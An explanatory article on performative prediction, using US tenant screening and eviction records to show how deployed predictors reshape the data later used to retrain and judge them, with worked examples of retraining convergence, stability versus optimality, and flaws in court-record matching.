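# How deployed predictors reshape the data later used to train and judge them

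## What does it mean for a prediction to change the data it is judged on?

In machine learning, a predictor is a formula that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a forecast. Banks use predictors to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals whether a patient will soon return, and landlords whether an applicant will pay the rent. People act on these forecasts, and their actions can change what happens to the borrower, patient or applicant. Researchers call this effect of a prediction on its subject performativity. It complicates any claim about accuracy, because the predictor helps shape the data that developers later use to check it and to build its replacement.

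### Training, scoring and the fixed source

Developers start with past cases for which they know both the features, such as income or old debts, and the label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to bring its forecasts as close as possible to the labels, as measured by a loss function. With squared loss, a forecast of 0.2 that a tenant will default gives a loss of 0.64 if the tenant defaults (label 1) and 0.04 if the tenant does not (label 0). Developers average the loss over many cases, including some kept out of training. They may also report ranking accuracy (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, and calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

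After deploying a model, developers collect new cases and eventually fit the model again on the newer data, which is called retraining. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes retraining as the way to cope in every application where a model changes its own data.

The prevailing methods treat features and labels as draws from a single distribution that prediction does not change (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*). This assumption is useful because, if it holds, held-out data resemble future cases, and developers can use old data to test how well a model will do before anyone uses it. The assumption is harmless for many tasks, such as weather forecasting, where the forecast does not affect the weather. It becomes doubtful when a prediction helps decide who gets a loan or an apartment.

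### Eviction cases and screening reports

US rental housing provides an example. An eviction usually begins outside court, with a notice telling the tenant to leave. If the tenant is still there when the notice period ends, the landlord can bring a court case. This step, called the eviction filing, creates the court record. A tenant who moves out on receiving the notice generally leaves no court record.

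A judgment is the court's ruling for either side, and many filings never reach one because the landlord drops the case or the parties settle. Even after a judgment for the landlord, an eviction is executed only when an officer, such as a sheriff, enforces the order and removes the tenant. The gap between filings and executed evictions widened during the COVID-19 pandemic because federal and state protections kept many landlords from completing evictions, yet their filings could still appear in background checks.

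Commercial vendors sell those checks to landlords as tenant screening reports. *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers 17 of these vendors. A standard screening report might contain an identity check, a credit history, criminal records and an eviction history. More expensive versions can add employment, past rent payments and a risk score. Some vendors apply cut-off rules that the landlord chooses, and others run their own models. The output may be as short as "accept," "accept with conditions" or "reject." Actual rent payments are mostly missing, since industry estimates suggest that only about 2 percent of renters have them in their credit files.

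Vendors also predict different outcomes. TransUnion's definition of a bad outcome covered evictions, three or more late payments, and insufficient funds. RealPage's used payment defaults, the balance a tenant owed on leaving, or the share of tenants who moved out. So the same tenancy could count as a failure in one vendor's data and a success in another's.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a tenant named Maria applies for a new apartment. Three years ago, her landlord filed a case against her over a late payment, then dropped it when she paid. The new apartment's landlord orders a report on her. The vendor's software finds the old filing, and its model combines the filing with her credit history to produce a low score. The landlord receives the score with a recommendation to reject her, and he does.

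Maria applies elsewhere, paying a fee each time, and ends up in a place that takes more of her wages than the first would have. One month she can't pay the full rent. Her new landlord files for eviction, which creates a second court record, and her next screening report lists both filings. When the vendor retrains its model, Maria's history may enter the data as a case in which an old filing came before a new one, which makes old filings look like a good predictor of new ones.

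Each step in this story is an empirical claim, and any step could be weak or missing. Maria might have fallen behind in the first apartment too, in which case the score predicted a problem it did not cause. Retraining is the hardest step to check from outside. The CFPB knew of no objective validation of the vendors' models and no detailed description of their variables or weights, so outsiders must largely infer how a given vendor reuses later court records.

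However, part of this feedback loop can operate without retraining. An eviction record is an input to the score, and vendors also list eviction among the outcomes the score should predict. A new eviction filing changes Maria's next report even if the vendor never updates the model.

### Three ways to change the data

Maria's story mixes three ways a deployed model can change the data it is judged on. The model can change the outcome itself, determine whose outcomes people see, or change what people record while behavior stays the same.

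The standard example of a prediction that alters the outcome comes from lending. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that estimates a high risk of default and responds with a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that borrowers with a certain profile default 10 percent of the time at a low rate and 20 percent of the time at a high one. If the current model marks them all as risky, they all pay the high rate, and 20 percent of those in the bank's files default. A developer who trains a model on those files will get an estimate of 20 percent, and the cases kept back for testing will have the same default rate. If a different model leads the bank to offer the low rate, defaults fall to 10 percent, and to the bank the relation between features and repayment appears to have shifted. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues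 point out more generally that the relation found in the data always depends on which model was in use when the data were collected.

People can also respond by changing their features. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions bank customers who rearrange their finances to get a better score. The score may then no longer work.

Selection produces what researchers call selective labels, which are outcomes seen only for people who received one particular decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the usual example, bail. Courts want to predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss a hearing or commit another crime, but they can't find out when a judge detains the defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds the example of child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are seen only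 in the cases that staff chose to investigate.

Landlords are in the same position. Say 100 people apply, the landlord turns away the 40 who have a filing on their report, and 6 of the other 60 fall behind on rent. The failure rate among accepted tenants is 10 percent. Among the 40 it could be 5 percent or 60 percent, and the landlord's files would look the same. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on such files estimates risk among people already selected by someone, not among everyone who might apply. Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving extra weight to similar cases they did observe, but this requires every kind of applicant to have had some real chance of acceptance. If landlords always refuse people with a filing, their files contain no tenants with a filing to give extra weight to.

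The gap affects testing as much as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. Court records cannot show how a tenancy that the landlord refused would have gone. A rejected applicant still has to live somewhere and may turn up in a later filing, but that filing describes how the applicant fared after the rejection.

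A prediction can also change the data by affecting what gets recorded, which is the least obvious route. Suppose two tenants each pay their rent in full, ten days late. Before they pay, the landlord immediately files a court case against the one who moved in with a poor screening score, but only sends a reminder to the one who had a good score. The first tenant now has a court record and the second doesn't, although both behaved identically. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes the outcome people care about from the proxy that stands in for it in the data, and past decisions can influence both.

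Tenants who behave the same way can have different records. The CFPB cites research on eviction cases that never reached a resolution, which found that four states purged them and five kept them open to the public. A tenant in South Carolina could therefore have a filing on a screening report when a similar tenant in Nebraska would not. State practice causes that difference, not a model, so it is evidence that recording matters but not that screening scores affect recording.

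### Self-fulfilling, self-negating, or just the economy

A prediction is self-fulfilling if using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating if using it makes that outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the difference with two hospital models. One estimates a patient's chance of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will return to the hospital, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that prevents the return.

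The readmission model will look wrong in the later data because the hospital used its predictions to prevent readmissions. If developers retrain on those data without recording who got follow-up care, the new version may rate those patients as low risk. The hospital may then stop calling them, and they may be readmitted.

Whether a prediction makes an outcome more or less likely depends largely on how people act on it. A landlord who responds to a middling score by asking for a larger deposit drains the tenant's savings and may cause a missed payment. If the landlord offered a payment plan instead, the same score could help prevent one.

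Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Drift is the general term for a change over time in the data, or in the relation between features and outcomes. A recession can raise missed rent payments across a city, and a temporary ban on evictions can cut eviction filings to almost nothing. Fybish and Susnjak give population aging as a medical example of drift that the model doesn't cause. A triage model that changes which patients come to the hospital would cause drift itself.

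Most real drift is probably a mixture, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write it as one:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

Here θ is the parameters of the deployed model, and Dₜ(θ) is the data that arise at time t. D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, and Pₜ is the part that the outside world supplies. The outside share, αₜ, ranges from 0, where all the change comes from the model, to 1, where none of it does. The formula is a simplification. For instance, a recession might make tenants more sensitive to a rejection, and a mixture with a fixed D(θ) can't represent that.

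The distinction matters because developers tend to respond to both kinds of drift by retraining on recent data. That brings the model up to date if a recession has pushed up filings, but if the model's own rejections pushed them up, the next version learns the model's effect as though it were a fact about tenants.

### From Morgenstern to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not work with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that an authoritative published forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought this problem affected predictions about the social world generally, but not predictions of natural events.

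The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He illustrated it with a fictitious bank run, in which depositors believe that the bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. In Merton's definition, quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the belief must be false at first. Modern usage also covers a forecast that was partly right at the start, if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely.

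In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, published formal replies to Morgenstern. They asked whether a public forecast can change events and still come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that Simon wrote that he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. Let ŷ be the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose a candidate's vote share equals 0.3 plus 0.4 times the published forecast, because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 30 percent is then wrong, because it produces a share of 42 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent is correct, because it produces a share of 50 percent.

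They proved that such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when the forecast is 0, or above it when the forecast is 1, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1. If R has a jump, such a forecast may not exist. For example, if every driver takes a road when the forecast chance of a jam is under one half and avoids it otherwise, no forecast comes true.

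The proof guarantees that at least one correct forecast exists, but there may be several. In Merton's bank example, a confident forecast of either survival or collapse comes true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

This work influenced economics but had little effect on statistics and machine learning until Perdomo and colleagues introduced their framework in 2020. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the framework differs from the older theory in that the forecasts concern individuals instead of a whole economy, the features can change as well as the outcomes, and the model may be too simple to predict perfectly even when its forecasts are kept private. The framework centers on the distribution map, the D(θ) of the mixture formula, which takes a deployed model to the data that arise under it. Developers judge a model by its average loss on D(θ), so θ affects the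 loss through both the forecasts and the data. A model can reach a low loss by fitting people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict, which they call steering.

The basic framework also assumes that the map does not depend on history, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. Eviction records fit this assumption badly because they accumulate. Maria's second application starts from a longer file than her first, even if the vendor has not changed the model.

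## Does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

When developers retrain a model on data it has changed, they usually get a different model, which changes the data again. The models could keep changing forever, or they could move closer together until retraining makes no difference. The outcome depends mostly on how strongly the model influences people. Researchers have proved that retraining settles when this influence is weak enough. The resulting model fits the data that its own use produces, but a different model might have led to fewer errors or fewer evictions.

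### Stable models and optimal models

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on D(θ), the data that arise while the model is in use:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss and z is a single case.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. Developers who deploy it and retrain on the new data will get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. To find it, developers would have to compare all candidates, each on the data it would produce.

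Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, developers can fit a new model to current data and see whether it beats the deployed one on that data. They can't check optimality this way because current data generally contain no information about how other models would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never give developers a reason to change it.

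Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. In a version with tenants and made-up numbers, half of the tenants have an old debt on file. Without a model, 60 percent of them would miss a payment, compared with 40 percent of the others. The model forecasts a rate of 50 percent plus θ for tenants with a debt and 50 percent minus θ for the rest. Using the model pushes each group's true rate a further θ/4 away from 50 percent.

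The stable model has θ = 0.133. It forecasts rates of 63.3 and 36.7 percent, and the rates that follow match. The optimal model has θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70 and 30 percent, but the rates that follow are 65 and 35 percent. Its squared loss is still slightly lower (0.2300 against 0.2322) because it widens the gap between the groups' rates, which makes tenants' outcomes easier to predict. Squared loss does not measure whether tenants are better off.

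A stable model can also be a very bad one. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that, in the worst case, a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. Suppose every forecast came true, so that forecasting a 50 percent failure rate produced one. Every forecast would then be stable, and developers who started at 50 percent would stay there however often they retrained. Their squared loss would be 0.25, the highest possible here, while a forecast of zero would have no loss and no failures.

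### When retraining converges

The central theorem in the field, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020, gives conditions on three quantities, ε, β and γ, under which retraining reaches a single stable model from any starting point.

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. The theorem uses the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one data set must move to turn it into the other. If two models' parameters differ by 1 unit, the data that result from deploying them can differ by at most ε units.

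Training uses the slope of the loss to adjust the parameters. Smoothness means that this slope changes by at most β when a data point moves by 1 unit. Without such a limit, a tiny change in someone's income could greatly change the fitted model.

A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it forms a bowl that curves upward at a rate of at least γ. The bowl has one lowest point, and changing the slope by 1 unit moves that point by at most 1/γ.

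Put together, a change of 1 unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope by at most εβ, which moves the next fitted model by at most εβ/γ. If G(θ) is the model that developers get by retraining on the data from θ, then for any two models

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

When the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold. At 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds. These figures assume unlimited data in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved only that retraining gets close to the stable model and stays there, and their proof requires the ratio to be below 1/2.

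In this weak-influence case, the stable model is also a reasonable substitute for the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, so it shrinks to zero as the model's influence does.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their example without strong convexity, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is, and never reaches the stable model at zero.

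If the data jump when the model changes slightly, no value of ε is large enough, and there may be no stable model. The jam forecasts from the last section are an example. A forecast of 0 causes a jam, so retraining gives 1, which empties the road, so the next retraining gives 0, and the forecasts keep alternating.

Such jumps may be common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice," because doctors, schools and others often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. That seems too strong as a general rule, because if applicants' scores are spread out around a landlord's cutoff, a tiny change in the model moves only a few people across it, and the data for the whole population change smoothly. The jump remains if many applicants share a score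 at the cutoff, for instance because the vendor treats everyone with one eviction filing alike.

### A simulation with real borrowers and invented reactions

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on the records of 18,357 people from a public credit data set, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and penalized large parameters to make the loss strongly convex. In their simulation, people could change three of the ten features to get a better score: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines, and the number of real estate loans. After each deployment, the simulation shifted these features by ε times the model's parameters, and the researchers refitted the model.

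Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to settle when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the researchers saw the models oscillate at large values. The theorem's condition, ε < γ/β, held only in the run with ε = 0.01, although retraining also settled at other small values. The condition guarantees convergence, but a particular system may converge without meeting it.

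The simulation is weak evidence about whether real lending loops settle. The borrowers' records were real, but the researchers invented the borrowers' reactions and assumed that changing a feature never changes whether someone repays, which leaves out the self-fulfilling case where a bad score causes a default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports no known work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying many models in the real world, which would be expensive and possibly unethical. So researchers have proved what happens when ε is small, but have not measured ε for tenant screening or most other uses.

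### The squared-loss case in numbers

Hardt studied a simpler setting in July 2026, in which one can follow retraining by hand. Suppose that for a given kind of case, the average outcome after deploying a forecast f is

average outcome = s + b · f

Here s is the part of the outcome the model does not influence, which Hardt calls the stable signal. The strength of the feedback is b. The forecast is self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-negating when b is negative.

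Under squared loss, the best single forecast for a group of cases is their average outcome. Developers who retrain on the data from f will therefore get

f(next) = s + b · f

Retraining changes nothing when f = s + b · f, so the fixed point is f = s/(1 − b). Subtracting it from both sides of the update f → s + b · f shows that each round multiplies the difference between f and the fixed point by b. Retraining therefore converges if b is between −1 and 1.

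Suppose 10 percent of a group of tenants would fail to pay if nobody made a forecast (s = 0.10), and each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point to the true rate (b = 0.5) because landlords demand larger deposits. The first model learns a rate of 10 percent. Its use raises the rate to 15 percent, the next model raises it to 17.5 percent, and the forecasts approach 20 percent. An initial forecast of 60 percent would lead to the same result, falling to 40, 30 and 25 percent on the way to 20. Retraining removes the initial error, but the forecasts still cause half of the final failure rate.

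The 20 percent forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, but it isn't optimal. Its squared loss on yes-or-no outcomes is 0.16. A forecast of zero would be wrong, since 10 percent of tenants would still fail to pay, but its loss would be only 0.10 because there would be half as many failures.

Now let b be 1.2. The forecasts go from 10 to 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3 percent, and the next one would exceed 100 percent, so the straight-line formula must stop holding by then. If the true rate stops at 100 percent, retraining ends with a model that predicts failure for everyone, and everyone fails. This model makes no errors, so it is stable and even performatively optimal, since performative risk measures only how well a model predicts.

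Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty, δ · f², to the loss, which makes large forecasts costly. If m is the average outcome, the developers now choose the forecast f that minimizes (f − m)² + δf². Setting the derivative to zero gives f = m/(1 + δ), so the recursion becomes

f(next) = (s + b · f)/(1 + δ)

with fixed point s/(1 + δ − b). Retraining now converges if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can tame feedback of any strength. With b = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the forecasts settle at 0.10/0.3, or 33.3 percent.

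| Setting (s = 0.10) | First five forecasts | Final forecast | True rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, no penalty | 0.100, 0.150, 0.175, 0.188, 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| b = 1.2, no penalty | 0.100, 0.220, 0.364, 0.537, 0.744 | does not settle on the formula | none |
| b = 1.2, penalty 0.5 | 0.067, 0.120, 0.163, 0.197, 0.224 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the penalized model settles on a forecast of 33.3 percent, but half of the tenants fail to pay. Developers usually add penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback by making every forecast too low. A forecast may therefore stop changing and still be badly calibrated.

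The derivation holds even if the model changes which kinds of cases appear in the data, as long as no kind disappears. A landlord who rejects everyone with an eviction filing breaks this condition. Hardt extends the result to language models trained partly on generated text and to logistic models, where the same recursion applies to the log-odds, so probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

### When the feedback differs between groups

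If b is the same for everyone, each final forecast is s multiplied by the same number. The forecasts are the wrong size, but they are in the right order because a tenant with a higher s still gets a higher forecast. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking by the stable signal but not the absolute numbers.

When only the ranking matters, Hardt also proposes rescaling the forecasts to a fixed overall size after every round. Under equal positive feedback, this recovers the right ranking however strong the feedback is, though slowly when the signal is weak. If a click on a video depends 90 percent on where the platform displays it and 10 percent on its quality, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error. The error here is the tangent of half the angle between the forecasts and the signal.

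The ranking may not hold when b varies. In another made-up example, 10 percent of tenants in group A and 12 percent in group B would fail to pay without forecasts. Group A has fewer savings, so a bad score does more harm there, and b is 0.5 for A but 0.2 for B. Retraining settles at 0.10/0.5 = 20 percent for A and 0.12/0.8 = 15 percent for B. Group A started out safer but ends up with the higher forecast. The data would match the forecasts, since A's tenants really would fail to pay more often.

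Hardt's formulas allow for this case and show that the forecasts still converge if the penalty is large enough for the group with the strongest feedback, but the groups can still end up in the wrong order. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, the forecasts settle at 10 percent for A and 9.2 percent for B. The order is right only if the penalty is above 1. At a penalty of 2, the forecasts are 4 percent for A and 4.3 percent for B, about a third of the true rates of 12 and 12.9 percent. A developer who cares about both ranking and calibration would need to know b for each group.

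### Estimating the feedback from two updates

Hardt shows that two successive updates are enough to find b. In the first example, the forecast rose from 10 to 15 percent and then to 17.5 percent. The second change is half as large as the first, so b = 0.5. Since 15 = s + 0.5 × 10 in percentage points, s is 10 percent. The developer can then calculate the stable forecast of 20 percent without further retraining. With a penalty, b is the ratio of the two changes multiplied by 1 + δ. The penalized forecasts in the table rose by 0.0533 and then by 0.0427, a ratio of 0.8, and 0.8 × 1.5 gives the correct b of 1.2.

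The method works only while the forecasts are still changing. Once the model has settled, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined, so developers who inherit a settled model can't use routine retraining to estimate how much of the failure rate the model causes. Sampling noise is also a problem. With 1,000 tenants per round, the second change of 2.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.65 points, which is too large for a useful estimate of b.

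A changing environment distorts the estimate of b even more. Suppose a recession raises s from 10 to 13 percent just before the second update. The forecast then goes from 10 to 15 to 20.5 percent. The changes are 5 and 5.5 points, so the developer estimates b = 1.1 and expects a runaway loop, although the true b is still 0.5. More rounds of data alone don't solve this, because s and b may both change in each round. The developer has to assume something about how they change, or get information from outside the loop.

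Retraining converges more easily when some of the data comes from outside and does not respond to the model. For their mixture, Lee and Zrnic show that if this share is always at least α, the limit on sensitivity loosens from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). If half of the data came from outside, a feedback of 1.2 would act like one of 0.6, and retraining would converge. But the stable model now moves whenever outside conditions change. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from tracking it is limited by how far it moves overall, so retraining keeps up with slow changes but may do badly when conditions fluctuate.

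### Using a mixture of models

The penalty changes which model retraining ends up with. Finding a stable model for the original problem, without the penalty, is very hard in general when feedback is strong. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even one stable model is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers know of no efficient method for either.

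The result holds even for squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. It is compatible with Hardt's simple formula because Anagnostides and colleagues limit each parameter to a fixed range and let each one influence the outcomes tied to the others. Without the limits, one could solve a set of linear equations. They also warn that raising the penalty until retraining converges may remove the equilibria worth finding.

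In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The developer keeps every model from T rounds of training and picks one at random for each new case. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Their proof uses regret, a concept from online learning, where a learner chooses a model in each round before seeing the data. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. For some algorithms, the average regret per round falls toward zero even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the learner's model. People who respond to a model are a special case of such an opponent, so the guarantee covers them however they respond. Farina and Perdomo show that, apart from chance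 variation, the mixture's distance from stability is at most the average regret. The result requires no limit on ε and allows people's responses to jump suddenly as the model changes.

In the road example, if developers retrain only on the latest round, their forecasts swing between 0 and 1 forever. If they start at 0 but retrain on all past rounds, each later forecast is the average of every outcome so far. The forecasts are then 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. Jams happen about half of the time, so no fixed forecast would have done much better on the same record. With a strongly convex loss, retraining on all past data always gives a stable mixture in this sense, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log T)/T after T rounds.

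This comparison uses the data the mixture produced, so it has the same limitation as stability in general. A mixture of models that all predict failure for everyone would pass if the predictions came true. Randomizing can also give two applicants with identical records different scores, which a lender or landlord might find hard to justify.

Applicants usually face several vendors' models at once. For this case Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier theorem by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues, which requires the squares of the vendors' ratios εβ/γ to sum to less than 1. Four vendors with a ratio of 0.5 each would fail this test, although each would pass alone. The regret argument doesn't require this condition. If every vendor uses a suitable algorithm, no vendor could have done better on the data from their joint history by switching to one fixed model.

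The number of deployments is a practical obstacle, since a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a method that repeatedly halves the set of remaining possibilities. It needs about d · log(1/tolerance) deployments for a model with d parameters, while the earlier method needs a number that grows as a power of 1/tolerance. They also proved that no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. With 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, their method needs about 90 deployments even ignoring constant factors, which would take more than seven years of monthly releases. The method produces a mixture of models, and if εβ/γ is at most 1, developers can average the models' parameters to get a single stable model.

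### People who respond slowly

So far, the whole effect of a model has appeared before the next round of training. Traffic may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that loan applicants can take years to learn how to react to a new scoring model. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj (2022) introduced a version of the theory for such cases, in which the new data depend on the old data as well as on the current model. Farina and Perdomo give their basic formula, where α is now the speed of the response:

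Dₜ = (1 − α) · Dₜ₋₁ + α · D(θₜ)

In this setting, a stable point is a pair of a model and a population, where the population has stopped reacting to the model and the model is the best fit to that population.

If the tenants with s = 0.10 and b = 0.5 respond gradually, the failure rate still approaches 20 percent, but more slowly. Suppose that in each round the rate moves only a fifth of the way to where a full response would take it. After the first forecast of 10 percent, it rises to 11 percent instead of 15, then to 11.9 and 12.7 percent. It takes 22 rounds to come within 1 point of 20 percent, compared with 4 when tenants respond at once.

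Slow responses can mislead developers in two ways. First, the forecast is off by only one percentage point after one round, so they may conclude that the model has little influence even though it will eventually double the failure rate. Second, if they apply the two-step method to the forecasts of 10, 11 and 11.9 percent, they get b = 0.9 and s = 2 percent. These values give the correct final forecast of 20 percent, but s is far below the percentage of tenants who would have failed without the model.

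The regret result also holds for populations with a memory, again without assumptions about how people respond. In that case, it guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. The simple formula also assumes that an old model's effect fades at a steady rate, which is more realistic for habits than for court records that stay on file.

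### A stable signal can be a biased one

Hardt's main example of a stable signal is the quality of a video, which doesn't depend on how prominently a platform displays it. The definition requires only that the model does not influence the signal, so a measurement error can qualify as easily as quality can. Retraining therefore doesn't necessarily uncover the truth, though the example suggests it does.

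Suppose 8 percent of tenants in each of two buildings fall behind on rent when no one uses a model. The first building's landlord files an eviction case against all of them. The second's files against half and works out a payment plan with the rest. Both landlords have always done this, and they ignore scores when deciding whether to file. If the label is an eviction filing, s is 8 percent in the first building and 4 percent in the second. With b = 0.5 in both, retraining settles at 16 and 8 percent.

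The forecasts converge, match the recorded outcomes and rank the buildings by their stable signals, as the theory predicts. They also double the gap, from 4 percentage points to 8, although the gap began as a difference in how landlords file. Retraining would remove an error in the first model's parameters, but the retrained model still attributes differences in landlords' filing habits to the tenants.

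## What do eviction records measure, and how do they accumulate?

An eviction filing records a landlord's decision to go to court, which depends on the tenant's conduct, the landlord's habits and the local cost of suing. Real landlords differ in how readily they sue at least as much as the two hypothetical landlords in the last section, one of whom sued every late tenant and the other only half. By the time a filing appears in a screening report, its outcome may also be missing, or it may be listed twice or under the wrong person's name.

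US landlords filed an estimated 3.6 million eviction cases in 2018, or 7.8 for every 100 renter households. Planetizen's *Lack of Eviction Data Obscures Extent of Affordable Housing Crisis* reports this estimate, which comes from the Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton University. The lab's newest counts cover 38 city areas and 10 states, which together have about a third of US renter households. Hartley (2026) reports in *Preliminary Analysis* that landlords in these places filed 1.23 million cases in 2025, or 7.9 per 100 renter households. New York City had one case for every 20 renter households, and Atlanta had one for every four.

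These rates are based on cases, not households. In Washington, DC, landlords filed 30,523 cases against 17,569 households in 2018. Baltimore had about 140,000 filings a year for 125,000 rental units, but far fewer removals, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Deterring Serial Eviction Filing* (2021). Court files also omit many forced moves. HUD, the federal housing department, cites a survey of Milwaukee renters which suggests that informal evictions, where the tenant leaves without a court case, may be twice as common as formal ones.

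### From the courthouse to the screening file

Courts typically record the filing date, the address, and the names of the landlord and tenant. The reason for the case is harder to find, and even if the court records it, an automated search may not pick it up. Most landlords allege unpaid rent, but the CFPB notes that some file because a lease has expired or they want to sell the property. *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) also describes cases in which the tenant did nothing wrong, such as when the landlord loses the building to foreclosure or names the wrong person.

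Screening vendors draw on more than 13,000 courts, and no government database combines their records, so many vendors buy from data brokers. These brokers may copy court files in bulk and refresh them only occasionally. If a broker copies a case on Monday and the court dismisses it on Friday, a screening report can show the case as open until the next refresh. The National Center for State Courts has warned background-check companies that online court databases are not official records and need further checking.

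RealPage disclosed in court that it paid a broker $0.22 for a court record, while verifying one by hand cost $7.00. Only 5 of the 17 vendors in the CFPB's sample advertised any manual verification, and some vendors do it only after a dispute or at a landlord's request. The CFPB suggests that vendors also have a commercial reason to include doubtful records, because vendors expect landlords to worry more about accepting a bad tenant than about losing a good one.

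A screening report can also list a single case more than once. If a court transfers a case to another courthouse, for example, the report may show two evictions. In a complaint against the vendor AppFolio, the US government alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent duplicate entries for the same case.

An eviction case can stay on a tenant's record for up to seven years, depending on the state, even if the court dismissed it or the parties settled (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). A tenant who gets one vendor to correct a mistake may still find it in another vendor's report, because the vendors hold separate copies.

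### Attaching a case to a person

Eviction files usually lack a number that identifies the tenant. Debt Collection Lab's *Enriching Court Data* reports that Texas criminal courts give each defendant an ID number but civil courts don't. A researcher who finds two eviction cases under the same name can't tell from the name alone whether they involve the same person. Matching on the address as well helps until the tenant moves, which people with eviction cases often do.

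Some vendors match records to people very loosely, using "wildcard" searches for part of a name, such as a first initial and a surname. The risk of matching a record to the wrong person is greater in groups whose members share fewer surnames. The CFPB cites census figures showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose Maria, the applicant from the first section, has the surname Lopez. Two landlords have filed against her, one at her old address and one at her current one. The court files also contain a case against a different Maria Lopez and one against a Miguel Lopez.

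| Matching rule | Cases on Maria's report | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First initial and surname | 4 | Two belong to other people |
| Full name | 3 | One belongs to another person |
| Full name and current address | 1 | Her earlier case is missing |
| Full name and birth date, if courts record birth dates | 2 | Nothing |
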